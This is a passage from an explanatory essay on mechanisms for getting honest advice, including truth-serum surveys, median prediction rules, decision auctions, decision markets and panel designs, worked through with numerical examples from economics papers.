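These results require the city to find out whether the hurricane came. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer prediction model that deals with outside stakes, so nobody seems to have established a similar limit for the BTS. Its predictions are also open to small lies. Suppose the client adopts the plan if "yes" is surprisingly popular. The advisor with the commission can answer "no" honestly and still help the plan by predicting fewer yes votes. At $2,500 per point and α = 1, her best prediction is about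 54% instead of the honest 58.6%, and the lie gains her about $12. If everyone did this, the average prediction for a bad plan would fall from 63.5% to about 59%. The plan would still fail with 50% of the vote, but the lies could change a closer decision.

### Voting without payments

Some clients cannot pay advisors to be honest. *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) studies unpaid panels whose members want the decision to match their own opinion. The paper's example is a debate between a team of prison inmates and a team from Harvard. Suppose each judge has a 40% chance of favouring Harvard when it is better and a 90% chance of favouring the inmates when they are better. With three judges, a majority vote picks the better team 66% of the time. If the judges are honest, comparing their votes with their average prediction of the votes raises this to 75%.

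A judge who wants Harvard to win should instead predict that nobody will vote for it, so that any support looks surprising. A judge who favours the inmates should predict that everyone will vote for Harvard. If all the judges do this, Harvard's average predicted share equals the inmates' share of the vote. Harvard then beats its prediction only when it has a majority, so the result is the same as in an ordinary majority vote.

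Riley proves that no rule can avoid this if it meets certain conditions. The rule must treat the two answers alike and the voters alike, and must not involve chance. Honesty must also be best for a voter whatever she believes about the others, as long as her beliefs fit her prediction. Any such rule picks the majority's answer, except perhaps when some voter was certain that all the others would vote the same way. This is because voters' only reward is the decision itself. If one prediction helped a voter's side more than another, she would give it whether she believed it or not.

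A rule that involves chance can reward accurate predictions by slightly raising the probability that a voter's side wins, but the randomness also causes mistakes. Riley searched numerically for the best rule of this kind. For every panel size and set of assumptions about the voters that he tried, the best rule did not use the predictions. He did not prove that this is always so.

The result depends on treating the answers alike. In the running example, 80% of advisors favour a good plan and 50% favour a bad one. A client who knew this could adopt only plans with at least 65% support, and with a large panel she would almost always be right. Advisors would still have no reason to vote against their opinion. Predictions are useful because most clients don't know where to set the threshold. Riley's result implies that they can't learn it from voters who are all trying to win, but they might learn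 it from people outside the panel who don't care about the decision.

The assumption about what voters want matters even more. Riley's voters want their honest opinion to prevail, so a majority vote gives them no reason to lie. The advisor with the commission wants the plan adopted even though she thinks it is bad, so she will vote yes. Majority rule is not a safe alternative to the BTS when advisors have financial stakes.

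In practice some advisors probably are honest, and Riley designed the *median prediction rule* for such mixed groups. The client adopts the plan if

share of yes votes + λ × (50% − median predicted share of "yes") > 50%

With λ = 0, this is majority rule. Suppose λ = 0.8 and an honest panel splits evenly over a bad plan, with a median prediction of 63.5%. The left side is 50% − 0.8 × 13.5% = 39%, so the client rejects the plan. If half of the advisors on each side predict strategically, a quarter of the panel predicts 0% and another quarter predicts 100%, but the median doesn't move. If everyone is strategic, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

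In Riley's simulations, the rule made 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than majority rule when half the voters were honest. He assumed that an answer gets more support when it is right than when it is wrong, and that all levels of support consistent with this were equally likely. So in half of the simulated cases, most people would favour the same answer whether it was right or wrong. A client whose panels are less biased would gain less from the rule.

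The median also offers less protection when all the strategic advisors are on the same side. Suppose 20% of a large panel has commissions, says yes to a bad plan and predicts 0% yes votes, while the honest advisors don't suspect anything. The vote is 60% yes, which is above the median prediction of 58.6%, so the rule adopts the plan.

### Neighbours and grants in India

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) used real money to test how stakes affect advice and whether truth-serum payments counteract that effect. Their experiment involved 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra. They put the owners in 274 groups of about five neighbours and asked them to rank themselves and each other on income, profits, assets and the return they would get from a $100 grant. Two-thirds of the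 owners had a relative or close friend in their group.

A third of the owners later received a grant by lottery. Each person started with 20 lottery tickets, and in half of the groups the person whom the group ranked highest on certain questions would get extra tickets. The researchers varied two other conditions independently:

| What varied | Half the groups | The other half | Effect on accuracy |
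|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Reports were only for research | Top-ranked neighbours got extra tickets | Correlation with the true figures was 30–34% lower with stakes |
| Payment | A fixed sum | Robust truth serum | Payments improved reports about others, but did little for reports about oneself |
| Privacy | Reports stayed private | Neighbours saw each other's reports | Public reporting improved reports about others, but only without stakes |

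The neighbours knew a great deal about each other. When there were no stakes, the owners they ranked in the top third for returns went on to earn an estimated 24% to 30% of the grant per month, compared with an average of about 9.5%. When there were stakes, people favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. The payments reduced the favouritism towards relatives and friends, and Hussam and colleagues call the resulting improvement in reports about others substantial.

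This is valuable evidence because people had a real reason to lie and the researchers could compare the reports with other data. But the owners' incomes and profits came from their own survey answers, which may be inaccurate. The study was also another test of announcing that honesty pays, because an animated video told participants that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage, but didn't explain the formula. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour might change as people learned how the payments worked. Roth and Rigol (2016) estimated in an earlier field study, *Paying for the Truth*, that honest answers maximised respondents' expected payoff under the robust truth serum, though the estimate relied on additional assumptions.

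The experiment can't test the stake condition numerically. According to the online appendix (2021), the researchers gave only one extra ticket per question, which raised the chance of winning from 20% to 20.8% in a group of five with one grant. That increase was worth about 48 rupees, but participants may have imagined a much larger advantage because they weren't told the number of tickets until the rankings were over. The condition would at least explain why payments did little to improve self-reports, since most people probably value a grant for themselves more than one for a friend.

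Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but found a coding error in the table that compares the neighbours' rankings with data such as education and past profits. In the corrected table, owners in the top third according to these data earned extra monthly profits equal to 25.8% of the grant, slightly more than the 24.2% for those the neighbours ranked highest. Using both kinds of information raised the figure to 37.8%. The correction doesn't affect the results about stakes or payments.

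### Limiting an advisor's influence

If a client can't remove an advisor's incentive to lie, she can limit how much the advisor affects her decision. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out how much influence to allow when she knows only the probability that the advisor is honest. They have in mind AI systems, which may give harmful advice in ways that users can't foresee. The client therefore chooses the policy that does best if a dishonest advisor gives whatever advice hurts her most.

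For a yes-or-no decision on which the client has no information of her own, she should normally either follow the advice completely or ignore it. Suppose a good plan in the running example would earn her $150,000 and a bad one would lose her $100,000. Without advice she should adopt the plan, which is worth $25,000 on average. If she follows an honest advisor, she expects $35,000, because she avoids some bad plans. If she follows an advisor who always gives the opposite of honest advice, she expects to lose $10,000. If the advisor could be either type, following the advice is better than ignoring it only if the probability that the advisor is honest is above 78%.

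A client with her own evidence can use advice more gradually. She should accept the advisor's probability if it falls within a certain range, which Dworczak and Smolin call the *trust region*, and replace anything more extreme with the nearest end of that range. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient after an AI system has estimated the probability of illness. Missing an illness is as bad as testing a healthy patient, and all probabilities are equally likely for both the AI's estimate and the doctor's. Their formula gives these ranges:

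| Probability that the AI is honest | Estimates the doctor accepts unchanged |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None (she ignores the AI) |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI has a 75% chance of being honest and reports a 99% chance of illness, the doctor treats this as 64%. She then orders the tests only if her own evidence suggests at least a 36% chance, so the AI can't cause unnecessary tests just by sounding certain. But she also gives less weight to honest estimates near 0% or 100%, which are often the most informative.

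When only two answers are possible, an advisor who is honest half the time or less is useless in the worst case, because the lies can cancel out the honest advice. Cancelling it out is harder when there are more possible answers. Suppose ten plans are equally likely to be the best one, and an honest advisor always knows which it is. An advisor who lies has to choose among nine wrong plans, so the advice is useful as long as the advisor is honest more than 10% of the time.

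Dworczak and Smolin's client doesn't know which way a dishonest advisor will lie. In the running example, though, the client may know that the supplier's commission can only tempt her advisor to say yes. If there is a 50% chance that this advisor says yes whatever the evidence, a "yes" raises the probability that the plan is good from 50% to only 55%, compared with 62% for an honest advisor. A "no" lowers it to 29%, the same as for an honest advisor.

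## How can the right to advise be auctioned?

A client can protect herself from an advisor's harmful stake by deducting it or limiting the advisor's influence. She can also give the advisor a useful stake, a share of whatever she earns, so that they both want the best decision. She can use an auction to choose the advisor and set the price of the stake.

In an *advice auction*, candidates bid for the right to advise or decide, unlike in a market where clients bid for an advisor's opinion. Candidates know what they would recommend and what they expect it to earn, while clients can only guess at the quality of the advice.

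### The decision auction

A *decision auction* sells the right to choose an action for the client:

1. The client lists the actions she is willing to take and announces what share of the outcome the winner will receive.
2. Each candidate submits a sealed bid.
3. The highest bidder wins and pays her own bid or, in a *second-price* auction, the highest bid from anyone else.
4. The winner chooses an action, and the client carries it out.
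5. The client observes the outcome and pays the winner the promised share.

Suppose an engineer expects action A to earn the client $120,000, and an accountant expects action B to earn the client $100,000. Each thinks the other actions would earn less. If the winner of the auction receives everything the chosen action earns, the engineer bids $120,000 and the accountant bids $100,000. The engineer wins, pays the accountant's bid of $100,000 and chooses A, expecting a profit of $20,000.

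Under the second-price rule, neither candidate can gain by misstating what the right is worth to them. The engineer's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If she bid $90,000, she would lose the auction and miss out on the $20,000 profit. If the accountant bid $130,000, he would win, but he would pay $120,000 for something he values at $100,000. If winners paid their own bids instead, an honest bid would leave no profit, so candidates would bid less than they expected to earn, and the client could no longer read their estimates from their bids.

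Selling the whole outcome amounts to selling the project. The client can sell a 1% share instead:

| | Whole outcome | 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's bid | $120,000 | $1,200 |
| Accountant's bid | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Price the engineer pays | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Engineer's expected profit | $20,000 | $200 |
| Client's expected income, if the engineer is right | $100,000 | $119,800 |

The smaller share leaves the client with more money on average but nearly all the risk. It also gives the engineer less reason to choose well. If she agrees that B would earn $100,000, a bribe of just over $200 would be enough to make her choose it, compared with $20,000 if she owned the whole outcome.

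### One share for each action

In another version, the client auctions a separate share for each action. She takes the action whose share gets the highest bid and refunds the buyers of the other shares. She later pays the remaining shareholder according to the outcome. A candidate who bids too little for a good action may be outbid, and one who bids too much may win but lose money.

This version suits specialists, since a candidate who understands only action A can bid on that alone. The client also sees which action each losing candidate favoured. But if she ran a separate second-price auction for each action and compared the prices, she could choose an action that didn't attract the highest bid. Suppose the bids are $1,200 and $800 for the share in A, and $1,000 and $950 for the share in B. She would choose B at $950 over A at $800. She can avoid this by comparing the highest bids and charging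 the winner the highest bid that anyone else made for any action, here $1,000.

### Why the payment must be a share

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that shares are essentially the only way to pay for a recommendation. In their model, an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The client follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays according to a *decision scoring rule*. A rule is proper if the expert can do no better than to recommend the action that is best for the client and predict honestly.

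An ordinary scoring rule fails this test. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to fail. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast for the best action scores 1/4 on average, and an honest forecast for the other scores 1. The expert reports the probabilities honestly but recommends the action that is certain to fail, because its outcome is easier to predict.

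Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some special cases, a proper rule must pay the expert a fixed amount plus a non-negative multiple of the client's gain. The fixed amount and the multiple may both depend on the expert's report. The client can therefore reward honesty about the expected gain from the recommended action, but not about other features of the forecast, such as the chance of a large loss.

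To learn the expected gain, the client can sell the expert shares of the outcome at a rising price. For example, the client might charge almost nothing for the first shares and raise the price steadily, to $1,000 per percentage point when the expert has bought 1% and $2,000 when she has bought 2%. An engineer who expects the client to earn $120,000 values each percentage point at $1,200, so she buys 1.2%. This costs her $720 and is worth $1,440, for a profit of $720. If she recommended an action that she expected to earn $100,000, she would buy 1% and make only $500. The amount she buys reveals what she expects the client to earn. The prices must be the same whichever action she recommends, or she might choose an action because its shares were cheap.

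A second-price decision auction fits this pattern, although Oesterheld and Conitzer derive their result without auctions. The winner buys a fixed-size share at a price set by other people's bids.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several experts, assuming that each expert's evidence could support any conclusion. If the client wants the best decision given everyone's evidence, she must still pay each expert as a proper rule would. So no expert may profit from the project's failure, which rules out *short-selling*, or betting that shares will lose value. The client also cannot pay experts for changing her mind. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to the same expectations about the project's earnings and about what the other experts know, the expert must earn the same on average for reporting either, even if only one would change the client's decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer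 suggest setting each expert's reward in advance, based on how much the client would pay to learn what that expert knows.

The client has more freedom when experts have separate tasks. In one example, an expert who knows the best action recommends it and receives a share, while another predicts the outcome and receives an ordinary forecasting score. The forecaster can't change the decision, so she has no reason to make the outcome easier to predict.

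### Paying for forecasts of every action

A client might prefer to see a forecast for each action and decide for herself. In 1999, Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the outcome of every possible action. The client takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm showed that these markets can reward traders for lying.

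*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company invests in either solar or wind energy. The current market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3. The market pays traders for improving the previous forecast, measured by the quadratic rule. If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar market and pays her nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to score 2/9, or $222 at $1,000 per point.

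Her false forecast for wind costs her nothing because the company never tests it. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* also describes such manipulation as costless after the fact. An honest error can go uncorrected for the same reason. If traders are too pessimistic about an action, the client won't choose it, and nobody will profit from knowing better. A decision auction lets an optimist buy a share in the neglected action and see how it turns out.

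Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are strictly best in such a market only if the client gives every action some chance of being chosen. She must also divide each score by the probability of the action she took. Suppose she chooses wind with 99% probability and solar with 1%. She scores the solar forecast only one time in a hundred but multiplies the score by 100. Correcting the solar forecast then earns the trader 2/9 on average, whatever she says about wind, so she has no reason to lie.

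Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be marked, students have a reason to work on all of them.

The drawback is that the client must sometimes take an action she believes is worse. If A would earn $120,000 and B $100,000, choosing B 1% of the time costs her only $200 on average, but some alternatives may be disastrous or illegal. The payments also grow as the bad choice becomes rarer. In the solar example, at $1,000 per point, if the company chooses solar 1% of the time, the trader's average reward of $222 is paid as about $22,000 each time it does. According to Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, the client's possible loss has no limit if the probability of some action can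 come arbitrarily close to zero.

The decision auction avoids random choices and inflated payments, but it gives the client less information, because she learns only what the winner expects from the best action, not what would happen under the others.

### The winner's curse

The highest bidder may be the best informed, or just the most optimistic. Bidders who ignore this tend to overpay when they win, which economists call the *winner's curse*.

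In the running example, a good plan gains $150,000 and a bad one loses $100,000. A candidate with favourable evidence expects adoption to earn about $53,800, so she bids $538 for a 1% share. A candidate with unfavourable evidence would reject the plan, so she bids nothing.

With ten candidates, there is about a 99.9% chance that at least one finds favourable evidence for a bad plan. If the winner relies only on her own evidence, she adopts almost every plan, good or bad. Her share is worth about $250 on average, but she nearly always pays $538 for it.

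The auction also wastes what the losing candidates know:

| Whom the client follows | Client's average earnings before payments |
|---|---|
| Nobody (she always adopts the plan) | $25,000 |
| One candidate | $35,000 |
| The winner among ten candidates | $25,000 |
| All ten, adopting if at least seven have favourable evidence | $57,000 |

Adding nine bidders therefore makes the decision worse than consulting one candidate alone. More experienced candidates would adjust their bids to avoid losing money on average, but the winner still wouldn't learn what the others had found, except for whatever she could infer from the price. The problem is smaller when candidates propose different actions and each knows what her own proposal is worth, because the losers then know little that would help the winner.

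Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a scheme that uses everyone's evidence. Each expert reports what she has found and what she would recommend for every combination of findings that the others might report. The client looks up each expert's recommendation for the findings actually reported, follows the majority and pays each expert in shares. Honesty is an equilibrium because all the experts gain from a better decision. But the client must pay the whole panel, and ten experts with yes-or-no evidence would each have to consider 512 combinations of the others' findings.

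### Wealth, outside interests and hidden outcomes

Few advisors could pay $100,000 for the right to advise, which is one reason to sell a small share. But even a small share can lead the winner to choose a worse action if she can't cover her losses. Suppose action C has an equal chance of earning $400,000 and losing $300,000. It is worth $50,000 on average, much less than the $120,000 from A. A 1% share in C pays $4,000 or costs $3,000. If the winner can walk away from the loss, the share is worth $2,000 to her, compared with $1,200 for a share in A, so she bids up to $2,000 and chooses C. The client could require a $3,000 deposit, but that would again exclude candidates who don't have the money.

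An auction may also attract the people with the most harmful outside interests. If the advisor with the $10,000 commission finds unfavourable evidence, she expects adoption to lose the client about $28,600, which would cost her $286 on a 1% share. She can still bid up to $9,714, so she beats an honest candidate who bids $538. She would prefer rejection only if the client sold her a share larger than 35%, because her part of the loss would then exceed the commission. An honest candidate with favourable evidence would value that share at nearly $19,000 and might not be able to afford it.

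The online question *Manipulation resistance of futarchy* raises the same concern about *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal to base government decisions on conditional markets. A speculator who benefits privately from a decision will pay more for the shares than they are worth. The questioner has heard Hanson reply that other speculators will counter the manipulation, but is unsure how this would work in practice. In a decision auction, the others can't bet against the overpriced share. If they could, they would profit from the project's failure, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's result rules out when the client wants to use everyone's evidence.

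The most basic limitation of a decision auction is that the client can't pay a share of what the plan contributed if they never learn what that was. Meta-questions don't require an observed outcome, so they might help in such cases.

### When clients bid for advice

An auction in which clients bid doesn't require measuring the outcome of the advice, but it depends on how well clients judge advisors. *On the informational content of advice* (Nyarko, Schotter and Sopher, 2005) tested this with students. Participants chose between a safe $5 and an investment that paid $10 or nothing. They didn't know the investment's probability of success, which was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

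"Experts" had already played the game for 25 rounds. Clients, who would play only once, saw descriptions of 12 experts, two of them real. For each expert, they bid separately on three things: the results the expert had seen, the expert's estimate of the probability, and a recommendation to invest or play safe. Clients didn't compete with each other, because the researchers used the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method*. Each client states the most she would pay, a price is drawn at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. As in a second-price auction, her bid doesn't set the price, so she has no reason to misstate the most she would pay.

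| What the client could buy | Value with a rational expert | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Results of 25 rounds | $1.20 | $1.56 |
| Expert's estimate | $1.20 | about $0.88 |
| Recommendation | $1.20 | $0.77 |

All three have the same value because a rational expert would recommend investing exactly when a rational client who had seen the results would invest. Clients seem to have doubted that the experts were rational, which could justify a lower bid for advice but can't explain the high bids for raw results. Even knowing the exact probability would be worth only $1.25 to a client who cared about her average earnings.

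The clients' doubts about the experts were mostly unnecessary. After 25 rounds, 89% of the experts gave the recommendation that followed from their results, and most of the others had seen results that were close to even. Clients also judged the experts imperfectly. On average they bid the most for recommendations from economics students, 87% of whom gave the right one, while all 17 students in the small science and mathematics group did. Clients did respond to performance, bidding about 64 cents more in the combined analysis for an expert who had earned the most than for one who had earned the least. They also bid about 13 cents less for female experts.

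*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) studied whether clients learn from the advice they receive. At the Toulouse School of Economics, 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised advisor was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. Participants received free advice before their first guess and could buy more from the same advisor before their second. The extra advice cost 5 points in most rounds, and a correct guess earned 500. Participants didn't find out whether their first guess was right until the round ended.

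When seven balls are green, advice to guess blue should make a participant doubt the advisor. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the advisor is perfect falls from 50% to 38%, whereas advice to guess green raises it to 58%. Further advice is worth about 46 points after "green" and nothing after "blue". Yet participants bought it equally often in both cases, and those who wanted to buy offered about the same price. When the researchers asked about the advisor's quality, about half never changed their estimates in response to the advice. Participants who rated an advisor more highly weren't more likely to buy from it.

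Many participants followed simpler rules. Depending on the version of the experiment, 22% to 34% of them always bought all the advice on offer or never bought any. The others tended to repeat their previous choice if their last guess had been correct, although each round had a new advisor. When two advisors disagreed, one had to be perfect and the other defective. Participants should then have bought only from the one that had said "green", but they tended to buy from both or neither.

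Bregolin and colleagues didn't pay participants for accurate estimates of the advisor's quality, and clients may judge human advisors more carefully than computerised ones. But if real clients behave like the participants, an advisor who works hard to improve her advice may not be able to charge more for it. In a decision auction, she could bid on her own advice and profit from the better outcome, without first convincing the client that her advice was good.

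## How could meta-questions be built into an advice auction?

No published mechanism appears to both auction the right to advise and pay the candidates by a truth serum. One reason may be that bidders care about the results computed from their answers, since their answers may affect who wins and at what price. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), papers on peer prediction had until then considered only respondents who don't care about those results.

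The closest published design keeps the auction separate from the meta-questions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) proposes that authors bid for reviewers' time at a conference. The highest bidders get their papers reviewed, and each pays the highest losing bid in an artificial currency that the conference uses to pay the reviewers. A reviewer scores a paper, predicts a second reviewer's score, sees a third reviewer's score and revises her prediction. She earns more if her predictions are accurate. She also earns more if a colleague predicts her score better after seeing another reviewer's score, which is more likely if both scores are honest.

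Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium on the questions that all three reviewers have examined. But in their auction the clients bid, and bidding ends before reviewing starts, so a reviewer can't use her answers to get a better price, as someone who both bids and answers in an advice auction might.

### Asking bidders about each other

Auction theorists studied bidders' beliefs about each other long before BTS. In two papers, published in 1985 and 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that if bidders' information is correlated, a seller who knows the correlation can extract that information by adding side bets on what rivals will report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites both papers.

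In the running example, a candidate with favourable evidence could gain $50 in an auction by claiming the opposite. The client attaches a bet to that claim. Anyone who reports unfavourable evidence wins $298 if a randomly chosen rival reports the same, and loses $210 otherwise. A candidate who has unfavourable evidence puts the chance of a match at 41.4%, so she expects to break even. A liar puts it at only 31.5%, so she expects to lose $50 on the bet, which cancels her gain from lying.

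This is a form of peer prediction, because the client must know the prior to calculate the bet. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the best auction depends heavily on the joint distribution of all the buyers' signals and values, which can be extremely complex. The bets are also several times larger than the temptation, and they grow as the two types of candidate hold more similar beliefs.

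A more recent approach is to ask the bidders for the missing information. In *Information elicitation mechanisms for Bayesian auctions* (2025), Chen, Li and Li consider a seller who doesn't know how much the bidders are likely to value an item. Some bidders may know this about each other, for instance because they have competed for years. Each bidder reports her own value and whatever she knows about her rivals' likely values.

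For a single item, the mechanism first picks a random bidder, who can't win, and uses her knowledge to assess some of the others. It then adds what those bidders know, always leaving out the current leader's knowledge. If the bidders' knowledge of each other is sufficiently connected, the seller earns at least 1 − 1/n of the highest possible revenue with n bidders, or at least 90% with ten.

Chen, Li and Li point out that scoring rules alone don't solve the problem, because bidders also care about the auction. They first make sure that a bidder can't lose by revealing what she knows, and only then add a score that gives her a reason to reveal it. This order is useful for advice auctions too, since a small payment is enough once lying has no other benefit. But a truth serum requires that a bidder can infer something about others' signals from her own, and she can't do that in their model because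 bidders' values are independent.

### Experts with interests of their own

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover disasters too large for private insurers, and that AI developers pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a BTS survey of experts, including the developers themselves, so a developer could save money by understating the risk.

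Trout suggests greatly raising the BTS payments or ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Ignoring the estimate removes the benefit of a low one, but a developer could then overstate the risk to raise its competitors' fees. Trout also wants most respondents to be independent experts, with heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. Participants couldn't survey other experts beforehand, because their predictions would then reflect that survey rather than their own information. The proposal has no bidding. Trout acknowledges that the BTS needs more empirical testing.

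A proposal in the online thread *Governance mixing auctions and futarchy* does combine bids with forecasts. Each member of an organisation states how much she would pay to have a proposal accepted, and predicts the price of the organisation's digital token if it is accepted and if it is rejected. The organisation accepts the proposal if

average bid + (average forecast if accepted)² > (average forecast if rejected)²

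If the average forecasts are $10 and $9, the proposal passes unless members would pay more than $19 on average to stop it. Members whose bids change the decision pay for the loss this causes others, and everyone pays a penalty for forecasting errors. The scheme's proposer claims this makes honesty the best policy. Someone questioned this in a reply and asked whether people would still want to take part, since token prices have no upper limit. The scheme also relies on forecasts of an observable price, so it doesn't help when the outcome is hidden.

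*Binary Decisions in DAOs* (Braz, Correia and Poças, 2026) designs a similar mechanism for expert councils that govern blockchain organisations. Suppose a council member would personally gain $1,000 from option A, but thinks it has a 40% chance of success, compared with 60% for option B. In the simplest version, every member receives a fixed reward if the chosen option succeeds and pays the same amount if it fails. With a reward of $2,500, her expected reward is $1,000 lower under A than under B, which cancels out her personal gain. With a larger reward, she prefers B. The full mechanism also charges members whose reports change the decision. Braz and colleagues prove that the decision follows the experts' combined beliefs if the budget per expert is large enough.

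A client couldn't simply add meta-questions to this mechanism. Braz and colleagues assume that after a public discussion, one expert's remaining private information doesn't help predict another's, so all the experts would make the same predictions about others' answers. They also assume that somebody will observe whether the decision succeeded, although they suggest peer prediction as a possible way to judge this.

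### Scoring the losing bidders

These parts can be combined into at least three advice auction designs. Nobody appears to have proved theorems about these designs or tested them, so the figures for them are only calculations from the running example.

One design addresses the waste of the losing candidates' evidence in a decision auction:

1. Each candidate submits a sealed bid for a 1% share, recommends yes or no, and predicts how many others will say yes.
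2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.
3. The client shows the winner all the recommendations, and the winner decides.
4. The client pays the losing bidders a truth-serum score.
5. When the outcome is known, the client pays the winner her share.

With ten candidates, seeing the others' honest recommendations lets the winner raise the client's average earnings from $25,000 to about $57,000.

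The auction gives candidates no reason to lie about the plan. They bid before anyone sees the recommendations, so a false recommendation can't change the price. Losing candidates have no share in the outcome, and the winner knows her own evidence whatever she wrote. The client can therefore use the robust truth serum with a low payment per point. At $100 per point, each honest candidate earns about $145 on average, which should be enough to get answers from candidates who have already read the file.

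Paying only the losers doesn't save the client money. A candidate with favourable evidence expects to earn $147 from her score if she loses, so she lowers her bid by $147. The client saves money by not scoring the winner but loses the same amount on the price. Leaving out the winner also distorts the scores. The winner almost always has favourable evidence, so on average only 61% of the remaining nine candidates have it, compared with 65% of all ten.

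*PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) shows a further danger of giving a prize only to people who haven't already won. It studies applicants who review each other, as when choosing papers for a conference. Suppose there are two places, one for the applicant with the best reviews and one for the applicant with the best truth-serum score among the rest. Ann has the best reviews, and Ben has the best score, followed by Cara. If everyone reviews honestly, Ann and Ben get the places. But if Cara can move Ben ahead of Ann by reviewing dishonestly, Ben gets the place for reviews and Cara gets the place for truth-serum scores.

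Lyon and colleagues avoid this by letting one person win both places, though that sometimes leaves a place empty. The client can likewise score all ten candidates, including the winner, for about $1,450. The winner can then both hold a share and be paid for her predictions. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, a client can reward an expert for predicting other people's evidence, which her recommendation can't change.

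Collusion remains a problem, because the robust truth serum pays candidates more if they all say yes than if they answer honestly. They could also agree not to bid against each other. A supplier's friend with a large commission could still win the auction and ignore the recommendations.

### If candidates see the recommendations before bidding

The client could instead publish the recommendations before the bidding, so that candidates can use everyone's evidence to decide what the share is worth. Honest candidates would then all value it equally, and competition would push the price up to that value. But a candidate with favourable evidence could say no to make the share look less valuable, then buy it cheaply:

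| Candidates with favourable evidence | Value of a 1% share | What the others bid after one false "no" | Liar's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 7 | $580 | $0 | $580 |
| 8 | $1,182 | $580 | $602 |
| 9 | $1,412 | $1,182 | $230 |
| 10 | $1,477 | $1,412 | $65 |

A candidate with favourable evidence expects this lie to earn her about $277. The score for an honest recommendation now has to outweigh that profit.

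Suppose the client sells a share of only 0.18%, so the lie is worth $50. On a very large panel, the truth margin is about 0.20 points, so the client must pay

$50 / 0.20 = $250 per point

She would have to add a flat fee of about $150 for each candidate to ensure that no honest candidate loses money at this rate. This estimate is optimistic because the margin comes from a panel so large that one false "no" would hardly affect the price.

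With ten candidates, the robust truth serum gives someone with favourable evidence only 0.043 points more for honesty than for lying. To prevent a lie that would gain a candidate $50, the client would have to pay about $1,160 per point, or about $17,000 in total to the ten candidates. If she sold the full 1% share, the total would rise to about $94,000, nearly three times what their evidence adds to the value of the decision. A client who knew the prior could prevent the same lie with a side bet that cost her nothing on average.

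### A panel that can't bid

The client can avoid this conflict by asking the meta-questions of a separate panel whose members aren't allowed to bid. Panel members don't profit from a low price, so they have no reason to understate the share. The client scores their answers, publishes them, and then holds the auction.

The robust truth serum works with a panel of three, as do mechanisms that Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) describe, in which two people answer and the third predicts one of their answers. If the winner follows the majority of an honest panel of three, the client earns about $42,000 on average. A panel of ten raises this to $57,000. At $100 per point, the robust truth serum costs about $440 for three members and $1,450 for ten.

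These figures assume that the members have already read the file. Reading it instead of guessing raises a member's expected score by only 0.03 points. If reading takes time worth $100, the client must pay nearly $3,300 per point to make the effort worthwhile, and each member then earns about $4,800. Three members would cost about $14,000 and improve the decision by $17,000, while ten would cost about $48,000 and improve it by only $32,000. A flat fee would be much cheaper if the client could trust the members to read the file anyway.

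A ban on bidding doesn't prevent bribery. On a panel of three, a bidder for the 1% share could gain about $470 by getting a member with favourable evidence to say no, if the other bidders knew nothing beyond the panel's answers. At $100 per point, this member would lose only about $4 by lying. The client could keep the members' names secret until the auction ends. Better still, she could keep their answers secret until the price is fixed. Bribing a member to lower the price would then be pointless, although bidders would have less information when bidding.

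In this example, the ten bidders can't add much to the panel's answers. The auction is more useful if candidates propose actions that the panel wouldn't have thought of.

### Paying a score instead of a share

A second design is for a client who will never observe the outcome, and so can't pay a share of it:

1. Candidates bid for the job of advisor.
2. The winner pays the second-highest bid.
3. She gives a recommendation and predicts the answers of a separate panel.
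4. The panel members also answer and predict.
5. The client follows the winner's recommendation and pays her a truth-serum score.

If the panel is large and honest, the winner maximises her expected score by being honest too. But the auction may choose the wrong person. Suppose ten candidates have already read the file and the client pays $250 per point under the original BTS with α = 1. A candidate with unfavourable evidence expects to earn about $12 from her total score, while one with favourable evidence expects to lose $6. The first will bid more, whether or not the plan is good.

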